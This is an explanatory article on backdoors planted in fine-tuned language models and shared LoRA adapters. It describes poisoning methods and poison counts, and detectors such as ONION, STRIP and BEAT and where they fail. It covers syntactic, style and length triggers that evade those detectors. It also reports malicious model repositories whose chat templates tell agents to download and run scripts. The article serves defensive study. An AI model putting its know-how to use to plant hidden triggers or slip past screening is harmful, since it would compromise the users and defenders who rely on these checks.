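# Detecting backdoors in fine-tuned language models from their behaviour

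## Backdoors in fine-tuned models and what a behavioural test can observe

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. On every other input, the model works as its users expect. Research on backdoors in neural networks dates back to 2017, when it focused on image classifiers, and has since moved to language models. People often download language models that strangers have fine-tuned, so an attacker can easily distribute one with a backdoor.

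Defenders can look for a backdoor by inspecting a model's weights or by running the model and studying its outputs. The second approach, behavioural detection, works only if the defender gives the model an input that triggers the backdoor, or one similar enough to the trigger to disturb the outputs. How similar the input must be depends on what the model has learned. When an attacker trains a model with one particular phrase, the model may learn to respond to a single word in that phrase or to a broader pattern. A detection method that assumes the wrong trigger can pass a compromised model as clean.

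### Tokens, fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, from a fixed vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of "Quartz ledger:", which one small model splits into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and it produces text by repeatedly choosing a next token from these probabilities. It computes them using large matrices of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights for a particular task, such as sorting e-mail, by training on a much smaller set of examples.

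Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new variant takes up as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction beside them. Let W₀ be one weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns. Without an adapter, the layer turns its input x into W₀x. With one, it computes

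h = W₀x + BAx

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but B and A together hold only r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapter at first changes nothing, and training then adjusts only A and B. (A constant, α/r, also scales the correction.) On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A user can load the adapter next to the base model, or add BA to W₀ once and keep the merged matrix, which adds no delay.

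### An invented example

Suppose a company wants a model that reads payment requests and answers "approve" or "hold", and downloads an adapter for the job. The adapter's author trained it on 2,000 correctly labelled examples and added 30 in which a plainly fraudulent request opens with the words "as agreed in Lisbon" and the answer is "approve". The phrase is the trigger, and the answer it causes is the payload. The poison count is the number of training examples that pair the two, here 30.

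The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. If the model approves 190 of 200 fraudulent requests that open with the trigger phrase, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model answers correctly. If it answers 480 of 500 correctly, its clean accuracy is 96%. The attacker wants a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy no worse than that of an adapter without a backdoor, because a drop in clean accuracy would make the owner suspicious.

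"As agreed in Lisbon" is the trigger's surface form, the string a reader would see. Other inputs may also set the backdoor off. The model may approve any fraudulent request that mentions Lisbon, in which case "Lisbon" is the anchor token, the one on which the backdoor chiefly depends. It may also approve requests that say "as agreed in Madrid". All the inputs that set the backdoor off, including the trained phrase, make up its trigger neighbourhood. A filter that searches for the exact phrase misses the rest of that neighbourhood.

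### How few poisoned examples suffice

A poison count of 30 is realistic. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive measurements, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the models output gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant it and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

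The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues bear more directly on adapters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate, which depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switches its answers from English to German. Attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to these runs, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which adds only a handful of examples over that range. They caution that other formulas could fit as well.

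The count depends on the learning rate, which governs how far each training step shifts the weights. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues varied that rate. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers sharply reduced the German payload, though not to zero. But a defender who does not know the payload cannot choose such well-targeted examples, and a person who downloads a finished adapter usually does no further training.

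The closest evidence for LoRA adapters is a single-author preprint, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, about 4.4% of the total, and obtained a backdoor that worked on every triggered test input. Needing so few examples is convenient for a malicious adapter author, who controls the whole dataset, but it matters far more to an outsider who can slip a few dozen examples into data that an honest author collects. The honest author would then unknowingly publish a backdoored adapter.

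### Adapters from strangers

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters from its users, according to Lelle. Users download these adapters and use them immediately, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no institution reviews them first. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running such models, reports that people also share adapters as attachments to proposed code changes, inside software containers and through cloud storage, and that nobody scans or signs these files as they would an ordinary program. As a vendor, Red Hat may be overstating this, but the survey also describes a lack of review.

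*LoRATK* (2024) examined shared adapters as a route of attack and tested what happens when users merge an infected adapter with a clean one. Lelle, writing two years later, overlooks this work and describes backdoors in shared adapters as a subject without a dedicated empirical study. The 2026 survey describes another method, which plants a backdoor in someone else's published adapter without the original training data. An attacker with such a method can republish an adapter that people already want instead of building a useful one.

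Whether anyone has done this outside research is less clear. The attacks on model hubs that security researchers described in 2026 put the harm somewhere other than in learned behaviour:

- In May, Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, described a Hugging Face repository with files named as LoRA weights. Loading them ran shell commands and collected sensitive files. The model's answers played no part.
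- The same month HiddenLayer (2026), in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, exposed a counterfeit of an OpenAI model whose loading script installed a program that steals passwords and other data. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) gives about 244,000 downloads, a number that the attackers probably inflated.
- In November a scan of 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories turned up five malicious ones. In the campaign that *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) covers in most detail, the attackers appended a Windows trojan to the model file, after the weights. They also altered the chat template, the text that wraps a user's message before the model reads it, so that every answer opened with a command that would launch the trojan.

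Three of the five repositories in the November scan come closest to a backdoor. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that their templates checked the user's message for certain words and then inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The condition was written in a template that anyone can open and read, not learned in training, though from the outside it looks just like a trigger and a payload.

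The security company AISLE claims in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that models with hidden conditional behaviour have "already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. None of these cases is a confirmed malicious adapter with a learned trigger. This is weak evidence of safety, because the tool that came out of the November scan checks files and templates without running the model and would miss a trigger stored in the weights.

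### Why an ordinary test set misses the backdoor

A careful user tests a new adapter on examples with known answers. In the payment example, the user tries 500 ordinary requests, none of which mentions an agreement in Lisbon. The adapter scores 96%, as an adapter without a backdoor would, and another 5,000 requests of the same kind would not reveal the backdoor.

Lelle's results show that a model can have a backdoor with no measured loss of clean accuracy. On a test set of 116 prompts, an adapter trained with no poisoned examples and one trained with 25 both had a clean accuracy of 95.7%, but the attack success rate was 1.7% for the first and 100% for the second. These are single training runs, and the exact match is partly luck. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned model did better on general benchmarks than a version they fine-tuned without poison. On 100 school science questions,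 the original Llama model scored 95%, the unpoisoned version scored 50%, and the poisoned version scored 75%, possibly because its training data was more varied. A user who treated a larger drop in ability as a sign of a backdoor would have suspected the unpoisoned version.

Guessing the trigger is infeasible if the defender needs the whole phrase. The small model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases. If a single token from the phrase were enough to set the backdoor off, 49,152 trials would cover every candidate. Whether the defender can find the trigger by guessing therefore depends on whether the model has learned to respond to the whole phrase or to part of it.

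### What the defender can see

Tests differ in how much of the model they need. The table takes the payment example again.

| Access | What the defender sees | Behavioural? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answer, "approve" or "hold" | Yes |
| Output probabilities | The probability of "approve", which may rise from 2% to 30% when a request mentions Lisbon while the answer is still "hold" | Yes |
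| Base model for comparison | Whether the same rise occurs without the adapter | Yes, if the defender compares outputs only |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers inside the model as it processes a request | No |
| Weights | The matrices A and B themselves | No |

Probabilities are useful because a near miss changes them before it changes any words in the answer. Testers can also compare the fine-tuned model with the base model to separate oddities the adapter introduced from those that were already there.

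Analysis of activations runs the model but is not a behavioural test, because it examines the inside of the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) classes it with other "execution-based" defences. Some searches for an unknown trigger are only partly behavioural, because they use the weights to choose the next candidate and then judge each candidate by the model's output.

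A customer who uses a model over the internet may see only its text output, while someone who downloads an adapter also has its weights. The defender in Lelle's set-up has the adapter and the base model and can test any input, but lacks the training data and the trigger. This defender can therefore inspect the weights instead of testing behaviour. Khilar objects that a behavioural test means running suspect software on guessed inputs. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues add that it is too slow for screening a hub with thousands of adapters. They also grant that its main attraction is that it can show the misbehaviour directly. A defender who has found a working trigger can demonstrate the backdoor to anyone.

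### Judging a model and judging an input

Screening before deployment gives one verdict on the whole adapter, whereas screening at run time gives a verdict on each request and can block a suspicious one while the model stays in service. Before deployment, the defender has time for thousands of trials but must guess at the trigger. At run time, the defender doesn't need to guess because the attacker has to send the trigger, but it may be hidden among a million honest requests, and the filter has only a moment to decide on each. A false alarm before deployment means losing one usable adapter, while a run-time filter that wrongly stops 1% of honest requests blocks 10,000 in a million.

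### Recall, false positive rate and AUC

Suppose a detector examines 20 backdoored adapters and 50 clean ones. If it flags 17 of the backdoored adapters, its recall is 17/20, or 85%. If it also flags 2 of the clean ones, its false positive rate is 2/50, or 4%. For a run-time filter, both rates are calculated over inputs instead of adapters.

Backdoored adapters are presumably rare, so even with a false positive rate of 4%, most of the adapters this detector flags would be clean. If 100 of the 100,000 adapters on a hub were backdoored, it would flag 85 of those 100 and 3,996 clean adapters, so about one flagged adapter in fifty would be backdoored.

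Most detectors give each adapter a score and flag those above a threshold, so recall and false positive rate both depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. For example, if three backdoored adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the backdoored adapter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold would have separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones in that test, but the developers might not have been able to pick it beforehand, and it may not work for the next batch.

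All three measures are unreliable when the groups are small. One of Lelle's comparisons has four clean adapters. A detector that wrongly flags half of all clean adapters would still flag none of those four one time in sixteen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues test 50 clean adapters for each model family and report no false positives. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 6% would flag none of 50 clean adapters about one time in twenty.

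## Screening inputs for the surface form of a trigger

A run-time filter has to detect a trigger that the defender has never seen. The oldest filters for language models examine only the text of each request, on the assumption that a trigger looks different from what an honest user would write. Later filters run the model and measure how its output changes.

### Three kinds of dependence on surface form

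The simplest filter searches each request for known strings, such as previously reported triggers, so an attacker can evade it by choosing another phrase. Other filters flag text that looks odd, such as a nonsense word mid-sentence, but they miss triggers that read like ordinary prose. Defenders can also rely on surface form when testing a model before deployment. They try examples of a category or layout, such as "any technical citation", and expect a backdoor trained on one citation to respond to others. The test finds nothing if the model has learned a narrower trigger.

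Suppose the payment adapter with the trigger "as agreed in Lisbon" has learned to respond to the word "Lisbon". Unlike string matching, a filter for odd text can work without knowing the trigger, but it misses this one because the phrase is ordinary in a payment request. Another defender puts "as agreed in Madrid", "as agreed in Oslo" and the same phrase with fifty other cities in front of fraudulent requests. This test depends on neither a known string nor odd wording, but it never includes "Lisbon", so the adapter outputs "hold" every time and the defender passes it as clean.

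Lelle found a failure of this last kind in a real adapter. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. With the backdoor fully established, other RFC references produced the payload 96% of the time on average. Citations with the same layout from ISO, OWASP and CWE, which cover other standards and software weaknesses, produced it 17% of the time. If trials were independent, a defender who tried five of these non-RFC citations would see no payload about 40% of the time. These figures come from one small model and one trigger.

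### Deleting words one at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a detector of odd text that researchers still use as a baseline. It uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable a sentence is. The measure is perplexity, which for a sentence of n tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

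ONION first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence. It then deletes the first word, computes the perplexity of what remains, puts the word back and moves on to the next. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. A large positive score means that the sentence became much more predictable once the word had gone. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model. Qi and colleagues set the threshold on clean examples, as low as they could without hurting accuracy.

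One example in the ONION paper is "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sentence has a perplexity of 600. Removing "cf" lowers the perplexity to 80, so "cf" scores 520. Removing "really" raises it to 620, so "really" scores −20. At a threshold of 100, ONION deletes "cf" and keeps the other words.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on BERT and on an older recurrent network, with film reviews, tweets and news articles. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. For BERT on film reviews with rare words as triggers, attack success fell from 100% to 38%. In these tests, the backdoor fired every time ONION left the trigger word in and 18% of the time when ONION removed it.

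ONION did worse when the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", inserted into the review. On the same model and dataset, attack success fell only from 100% to about 76%. This is probably because the words in a grammatical sentence help predict one another. Deleting one usually makes the text less predictable, so no single word gets a high score. ONION would have the same difficulty with the trigger "As agreed in Lisbon".

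In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ONION against backdoors in modern chat models, using it to score inputs instead of cleaning them. On two sets of harmful requests, its AUC was 0.93 and 0.97 when the trigger was a phrase, but 0.67 and 0.43 (worse than guessing) when it was a single word.

The same test included five published models, each with a different trigger string, which *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) lists. ONION's results depend heavily on how strange the string looks. Its AUC was above 0.98 on both sets for a run of random letters, digits and punctuation, but only 0.66 and 0.60 for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!"

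ONION never runs the model it protects, which is why its scores were identical for all three models that Yi and colleagues backdoored by fine-tuning. Its result for a request would be the same even if the model were clean, so by a strict definition it is not a behavioural test.

### Mixing the input with other text

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which was designed for image classifiers, does run the model. It exploits attackers' desire for a trigger that works on any input. Such a trigger should keep working when the defender disturbs the rest of the input.

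In one example, the attacker adds a small square to 600 images of handwritten digits and labels them all "7". The defender receives an image of an 8 and blends it separately with several randomly chosen digits. If the 8 is clean, the model's answer changes with the digit blended in, but if it carries the square, the model answers "7" every time.

To turn this into a score, the defender makes N mixed copies of the input, runs the model on each and measures how varied the answers are. The measure is Shannon entropy,

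H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of the copies on which the model gives answer i. A defender who can see output probabilities can instead compute H for each copy from those probabilities and average the N results. A low value counts as suspicious.

Suppose a filter mixes one payment request with ten others, and the adapter answers "hold" six times and "approve" four times. Then

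H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits

With two possible answers, the entropy H is at most 1 bit. If the request contains the trigger and the adapter answers "approve" all ten times, H is 0. If the adapter answers "hold" for one of the ten copies, H is 0.469, so a threshold of 0.5 would still catch the request. The filter would also block a routine, honest request if it gets "approve" all ten times, which may happen when it is mixed with ten other routine requests.

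With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP accepted fewer than 1% of triggered images across three datasets. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) then extended the method to text and audio in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*.

STRIP makes no assumption about what a trigger looks like, but it needs the payload to be the same whatever the rest of the input contains. That holds for a classifier with a fixed target label, but not for a chat model whose backdoor makes it obey any harmful request, because the answer then depends on the request.

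### Measuring a trigger's effect on a refused request

Yi and colleagues designed BEAT to detect backdoors that switch off a chat model's refusals. A successful attack can produce almost any text, but refusals all look much alike, so BEAT measures whether they disappear. It appends each incoming request to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and checks whether the model still refuses. An ordinary request has little effect on the refusal, but one that contains the trigger makes the model answer the probe as well.

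BEAT needs only the model's text output, and its steps are:

1. Sample K answers to the probe p alone, keeping the first ten words of each. The filter can store these and reuse them.
2. Append the incoming request x to the probe and sample K more answers.
3. Convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the distance D between the two sets.
4. Flag x if D exceeds a threshold ε.

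Yi and colleagues set K to 10. For D they use the earth mover's distance,

D = min Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · d(Yᵢ, Y′ⱼ)

where d is the cosine distance between two answers and the weights fᵢⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1/K over each row and each column. With two sets of equal size, this amounts to pairing every answer in one set with an answer in the other so that the average distance is as small as possible. Suppose two refusals lie 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a compliant answer lie 0.8 apart. If all ten answers are still refusals after the filter appends x, D is 0.1. If seven of them comply, D is (3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.8)/10 = 0.59.

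The model must refuse the probe consistently, since a trigger can't lower a refusal rate much if it is already low. Yi and colleagues choose the most consistently refused of ten candidates. They also cut each answer at ten words. A model usually refuses in its opening words, and detection got worse when they kept longer answers.

They report an average AUC of 0.996 over eight attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, BEAT flagged every triggered request in every setting, while the average recall of each competing detector was below 60%. They tested three models that they had backdoored by fine-tuning, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and the five published models mentioned above. When they cut the number of poisoned training examples from 50 to 10, the backdoor became less reliable, but BEAT's AUC stayed above 0.99.

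Zhong and Raghunathan then reran BEAT on the five published models, using its original code but different clean data. Yi and colleagues had measured false positives on 100 short prompts from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan mixed UltraChat with WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot. The table gives the AUC from the original test on one of its two sets of requests, and the recall from the rerun.

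| Trigger | AUC, original test | Recall at 2% false positives, retest | Recall at 10% false positives, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 0.995 | 1.9% | 64% |
| Random characters | 1.000 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| "SpyL4bb" | 0.991 | 32% | 98% |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 0.995 | 2.9% | 27% |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 0.996 | 8.0% | 43% |

They also fine-tuned their own backdoored models and saved 45 checkpoints during training. BEAT's recall on these checkpoints never exceeded about 21% at a 2% false positive rate, though it reached 99% or more on a few at a 10% rate.

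Zhong and Raghunathan trace the gap to the clean data. Real users write requests like "based on the passage above, can you summarize the theme". When BEAT appends that to a harmful probe, the model writes a harmless summary instead of refusing. BEAT detects the missing refusal and flags the harmless request. Their clean data also contained attempts to talk a model out of refusing, which BEAT flags as well. Yi and colleagues present that as an advantage, and a defender may well want to block such requests, but they count as false positives in a test for planted backdoors.

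Zhong and Raghunathan were promoting a rival detector that uses the model's weights, so they had an interest in a weak result for BEAT. But their explanation is specific, and anyone can check it by appending a request for a summary to a probe. The original clean set was also small and uniform. At a 5% false positive rate, 100 clean prompts allow only five mistakes, and short prompts of one kind give a detector few chances to make them. The later figures are the better guide for a service that handles varied traffic.

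BEAT doesn't depend on surface form in any of the three ways, but it does depend on the payload. As published, it would not apply to the payment adapter, which has no refusals for a trigger to remove. A defender who suspected that the payload was "approve" could perhaps use a plainly fraudulent request as the probe and look for incoming requests that change the adapter's answer to it from "hold" to "approve". Yi and colleagues did not test anything like this.

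### Triggers made of ordinary text

An attacker who expects a filter for odd words can avoid using them. In a syntactic attack, the trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening adverb followed by a subject and a verb, and the words can vary. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested ONION on triggers that leave a sentence's syntax intact and found that it missed far more poisoned sentences than it caught.

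Yi and colleagues expected syntactic triggers to be harder for BEAT to detect as well, since appending a request to a probe may break up the structure that the backdoor responds to. BEAT's AUC did fall, to 0.937 with one probe and 0.965 with three. ONION scored 0.758. Two older detectors alter the request and measure how much the model's answer changes. The one that translates the request into another language and back scored 0.655, and the one that deletes words scored 0.446. The test covered only one sentence template on one model, and it used the same kind of short clean prompts that inflated BEAT's scores elsewhere.

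A style attack uses the tone of the text as the trigger, so a request might set off the backdoor only when it sounds angry. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), ONION had almost no effect on such an attack, which still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on news articles and 100% of the time on a set of short questions after ONION had cleaned the inputs. When the trigger was a combination of inserted words, ONION left attack success at 26% to 50% on the news articles and 2% to 50% on the questions. ONION therefore still works against the triggers it was built for, but attackers can now choose other kinds.

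Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained models to misbehave when the input reaches a certain length, so the trigger is not in the wording. The backdoor can respond to length because a model has to track each token's position to read text in order. The attack also works in LoRA adapters, with a 100% success rate at each of the three ranks they tried.

They tested three existing detectors on this attack. ONION looks for odd words, and the attack used none. Even at ONION's most aggressive setting, attack success was 90.5%. The small drop was incidental, because ONION had deleted enough harmless words to shorten the average input from 100 tokens to about 90, which put some inputs below the trigger length. BAIT, a scanner that searches for the payload instead of the trigger, flagged none of the backdoored models.

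The results for STRIP are harder to read. The backdoor fired at 90 tokens or more, and each piece of text that STRIP mixed in added about 60. Wen and colleagues took inputs of different lengths, made 15 mixed copies of each and compared a backdoored model with a clean one:

| Length of the original input (tokens) | Mean entropy, clean model | Mean entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
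| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

After mixing, the shortest inputs stayed near or below 90 tokens, and the two models looked alike. The longest inputs went well past 90 tokens, the backdoor fired on nearly every copy, and the entropy fell sharply. But none of the original inputs was long enough to set off the backdoor on its own, so a run-time filter that flagged the 70-token requests would have blocked harmless ones. The low entropy is still useful evidence about the model, and a defender who compared the two models before deployment would have had good reason to reject the backdoored one. Wen and colleagues point out that whether mixing sets off the backdoor depends on the kind of trigger. If the backdoor fires only at one exact length, the added text can push the input past that length.

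They did not test BEAT. Its probe also lengthens every request, so it might trip a length trigger by the same accident.

Length is fairly easy to test once a defender thinks of it. Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model inputs with similar meanings and different lengths, and watching for sudden changes in behaviour. The learned boundary is also blurred, which helps the defender. One of their models, trained to reveal its hidden instructions at 64 tokens, did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies similar advice, with the example of comparing inputs of 500 and 5,000 tokens. That comparison would expose a backdoor that fires on everything above a threshold between the two, but could miss one that fires only at or near a particular length. The defender has to step through the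 lengths one by one to find the second kind, which takes at most 5,000 trials for lengths up to 5,000 tokens. That is about a tenth of the number needed to try every token in the small vocabulary of Khilar's example.

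## What a model learns from one trigger phrase

The attacker's training data do not determine which inputs will set off a backdoor. Because every poisoned example contains the same full phrase, a model will give the attacker's answer on all of them whether it has learned to respond to the whole phrase, one word of it, or its general form. The difference shows only when someone tries other inputs.

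### String, token or structure

Let t be the trained phrase, and let r(x) be the share of test prompts on which the payload appears when a tester puts the text x in front of each prompt. The attack success rate is then r(t). It is high for any working backdoor, but the rates for other prefixes depend on what the model has learned:

- If it has memorised the string, r(x) is high only when x is t.
- If it has learned a token, r(x) is high for new prefixes that contain that token and low for prefixes that lack it, even when they share the phrase's structure or category. The token is the anchor token.
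- If it has learned a structure, r(x) is high for any prefix with the same layout, whatever tokens fill it.

Lelle uses the term "token-level generalisation" when a model has learned to respond to a single token, the anchor token. To establish this, a tester has to show that the backdoor fires on new prefixes with the anchor token but not on similar prefixes without it. Lelle sets no cut-off for "high" and "low" firing rates, and some measured rates lie in between.

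### The classifier and its training data

Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI application ignore its instructions. The model reads a prompt and answers INJECTION or BENIGN. The data came from a public collection of 546 training prompts and 116 test prompts. Lelle's dataset card, *lora backdoor classifier poisoned v1* (2026), shows "What are ETFs?" labelled BENIGN and "You are Volkswagen. What do you think of Mercedes?" labelled INJECTION, because the second tries to give the model a new role.

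To plant the backdoor, Lelle picked injection prompts at random, copied them, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and a full stop in front of each copy, and labelled the copies BENIGN. The originals stayed in the training set with their correct labels, so the phrase was the only difference between two versions of a prompt with opposite labels. An attacker who knows the phrase can get an injection past the classifier.

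The adapter had rank 16, and training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples. With 25 poisoned examples in the set, the model saw each example five or six times. To measure attack success, Lelle put the phrase in front of the 60 injection prompts in the test set and counted the answers of BENIGN, so each prompt counts for 1.7 percentage points. Answers that contained neither label also counted as successes for the attacker. That could inflate the rates, but probably not by much, since clean Qwen adapters had rates of 0% to 2% under the same rule.

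### How attack success rises with the poison count

The backdoor did not work on this model with 10 or fewer poisoned examples, but it worked every time with 25. Lelle then trained three adapters at each count from 15 to 24 and repeated part of the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

| Poison count | Attack success, Qwen 1.5B | Attack success, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
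| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |
| 50 | 100%* | 100%* |

An asterisk marks a single training run, and the other figures are means of three runs. On the smaller model, average attack success passed 90% at 23 examples. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every count from 15 to 24 examples, with no downward trend.

The transition zone is the range of example counts in which a backdoor works only some of the time. On the smaller model, it runs from about 15 to 22 examples, and results within it vary a good deal from run to run. At 22 examples, the standard deviation across the three runs was 22 percentage points, and the mean was lower than at 21. Lelle attributes this to the choice of prompts, suggesting that some injections are more effective than others. But the same random seed set the choice of prompts, the adapter's starting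 weights and the order of training, so these runs can't separate their effects.

The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. Its transition zone lies at about 5 to 10, and the three runs at 5 examples gave 3%, 15% and 58%. Souly and colleagues, who pretrained models of many sizes, found that the number needed barely changed with size. The two results come from different kinds of training, and Lelle compares only two sizes. Adapter rank also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples on the smaller model, adapters of rank 8 averaged 53%, while all three of rank 32 reached 100%.

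### Which other prefixes set the backdoor off

Lelle expected the model to learn a structure, something like "a technical authority followed by a section number", because a structure seemed more compact than a particular string. The test used 42 prefixes in ten categories, each placed in front of the injection prompts. The table compares the rates expected from each kind of learning with the average rates for the adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples.

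| Prefix | Memorised string | Anchor token "RFC" | Learned structure | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | Fires | Fires | Fires | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | No | Fires | Fires | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | No | Fires | No | 90% |
| Other authorities with a section number | No | No | Fires | 17% |
| Other authorities without a section number | No | No | No | 18% |
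| Section references alone | No | No | No | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | No | No | No | 3% |

The 96% for new RFC citations shows that the model had not just memorised a string. These citations had a different RFC number, section number or opening word, such as "see" instead of "per", so the model did not need the number 8472 or the exact wording.

The 17% rate for other authorities is the main evidence that the model did not learn the trigger's structure. Prefixes such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" have the same layout as the trained phrase, so a model that had learned the layout would respond to them about as often as to a new RFC. Without the section number, the rate for these authorities was about the same, at 18%. Removing it also made little difference to RFC citations, so the model had not learned to require an RFC and a section together. Section references alone, legal citations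 with section-like numbering (5%) and plain claims of authority (1%) had almost no effect.

The right baseline for these figures is the 3% for random phrases. The same adapter failed to label about 10% of injection prompts as INJECTION when they had no prefix, so an irrelevant prefix seems to make it slightly more likely to label them correctly. Compared with the baseline, the 5% for section references is negligible, but the 17% for other authorities is a real effect. An adapter trained without poison scored 0% on the other authorities.

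Lelle reads the 17% as a weak response to structure that the model learned alongside "RFC". Another possibility is that "per", the trained phrase's opening word, adds to the effect of a familiar-looking acronym. The highest rate outside the RFC group, 35% to 38%, came from "as per ISO 27001 Annex A". Two other prefixes that Lelle singles out, at 17% to 20%, begin "per OWASP" and "per CWE-89". All three contain "per" and the name of a technical standard. "Per" can't be enough by itself on this model, because some of the section references and legal citations also opened with it and hardly ever worked.

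The gap between 96% and 17% is far too large to be explained by the small number of test prompts, and the adapter with 25 poisoned examples had a similar gap, 92% against 20%. The exact anchor is less clear, because Lelle describes the learned feature as "RFC" followed by a number, but no test category separates the word from the number. The battery also puts every candidate at the start of the prompt, as in training, so it does not show how the model responds to an RFC mentioned mid-request.

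### How the backdoor spreads as the poison count grows

Lelle gave the same prefixes to adapters with lower poison counts, one adapter at each count.

| Prefix | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
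| Other authorities with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 20 poisoned examples, a new RFC citation was half as effective as the trained phrase, and with 25 it was almost as effective. Lelle suggests that the model at first nearly memorises the string, then reorganises around the more compact feature "RFC" as it sees more examples. Doubling the number of examples from 25 to 50 did not extend the backdoor to other authorities, so the extra examples did not teach the model a structure more general than the token.

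The practical finding holds for these adapters: a weak backdoor responds weakly to near misses, which makes it harder to find by guessing. The proposed reorganisation has less support. If the model moved steadily from the string to the token as examples were added, new citations should have been least effective, relative to the trained phrase, at the lowest count. They were 64% as effective as the trained phrase at 15 examples and 49% as effective at 20. With one adapter at each count, that dip may be noise, but it does not support a steady shift.

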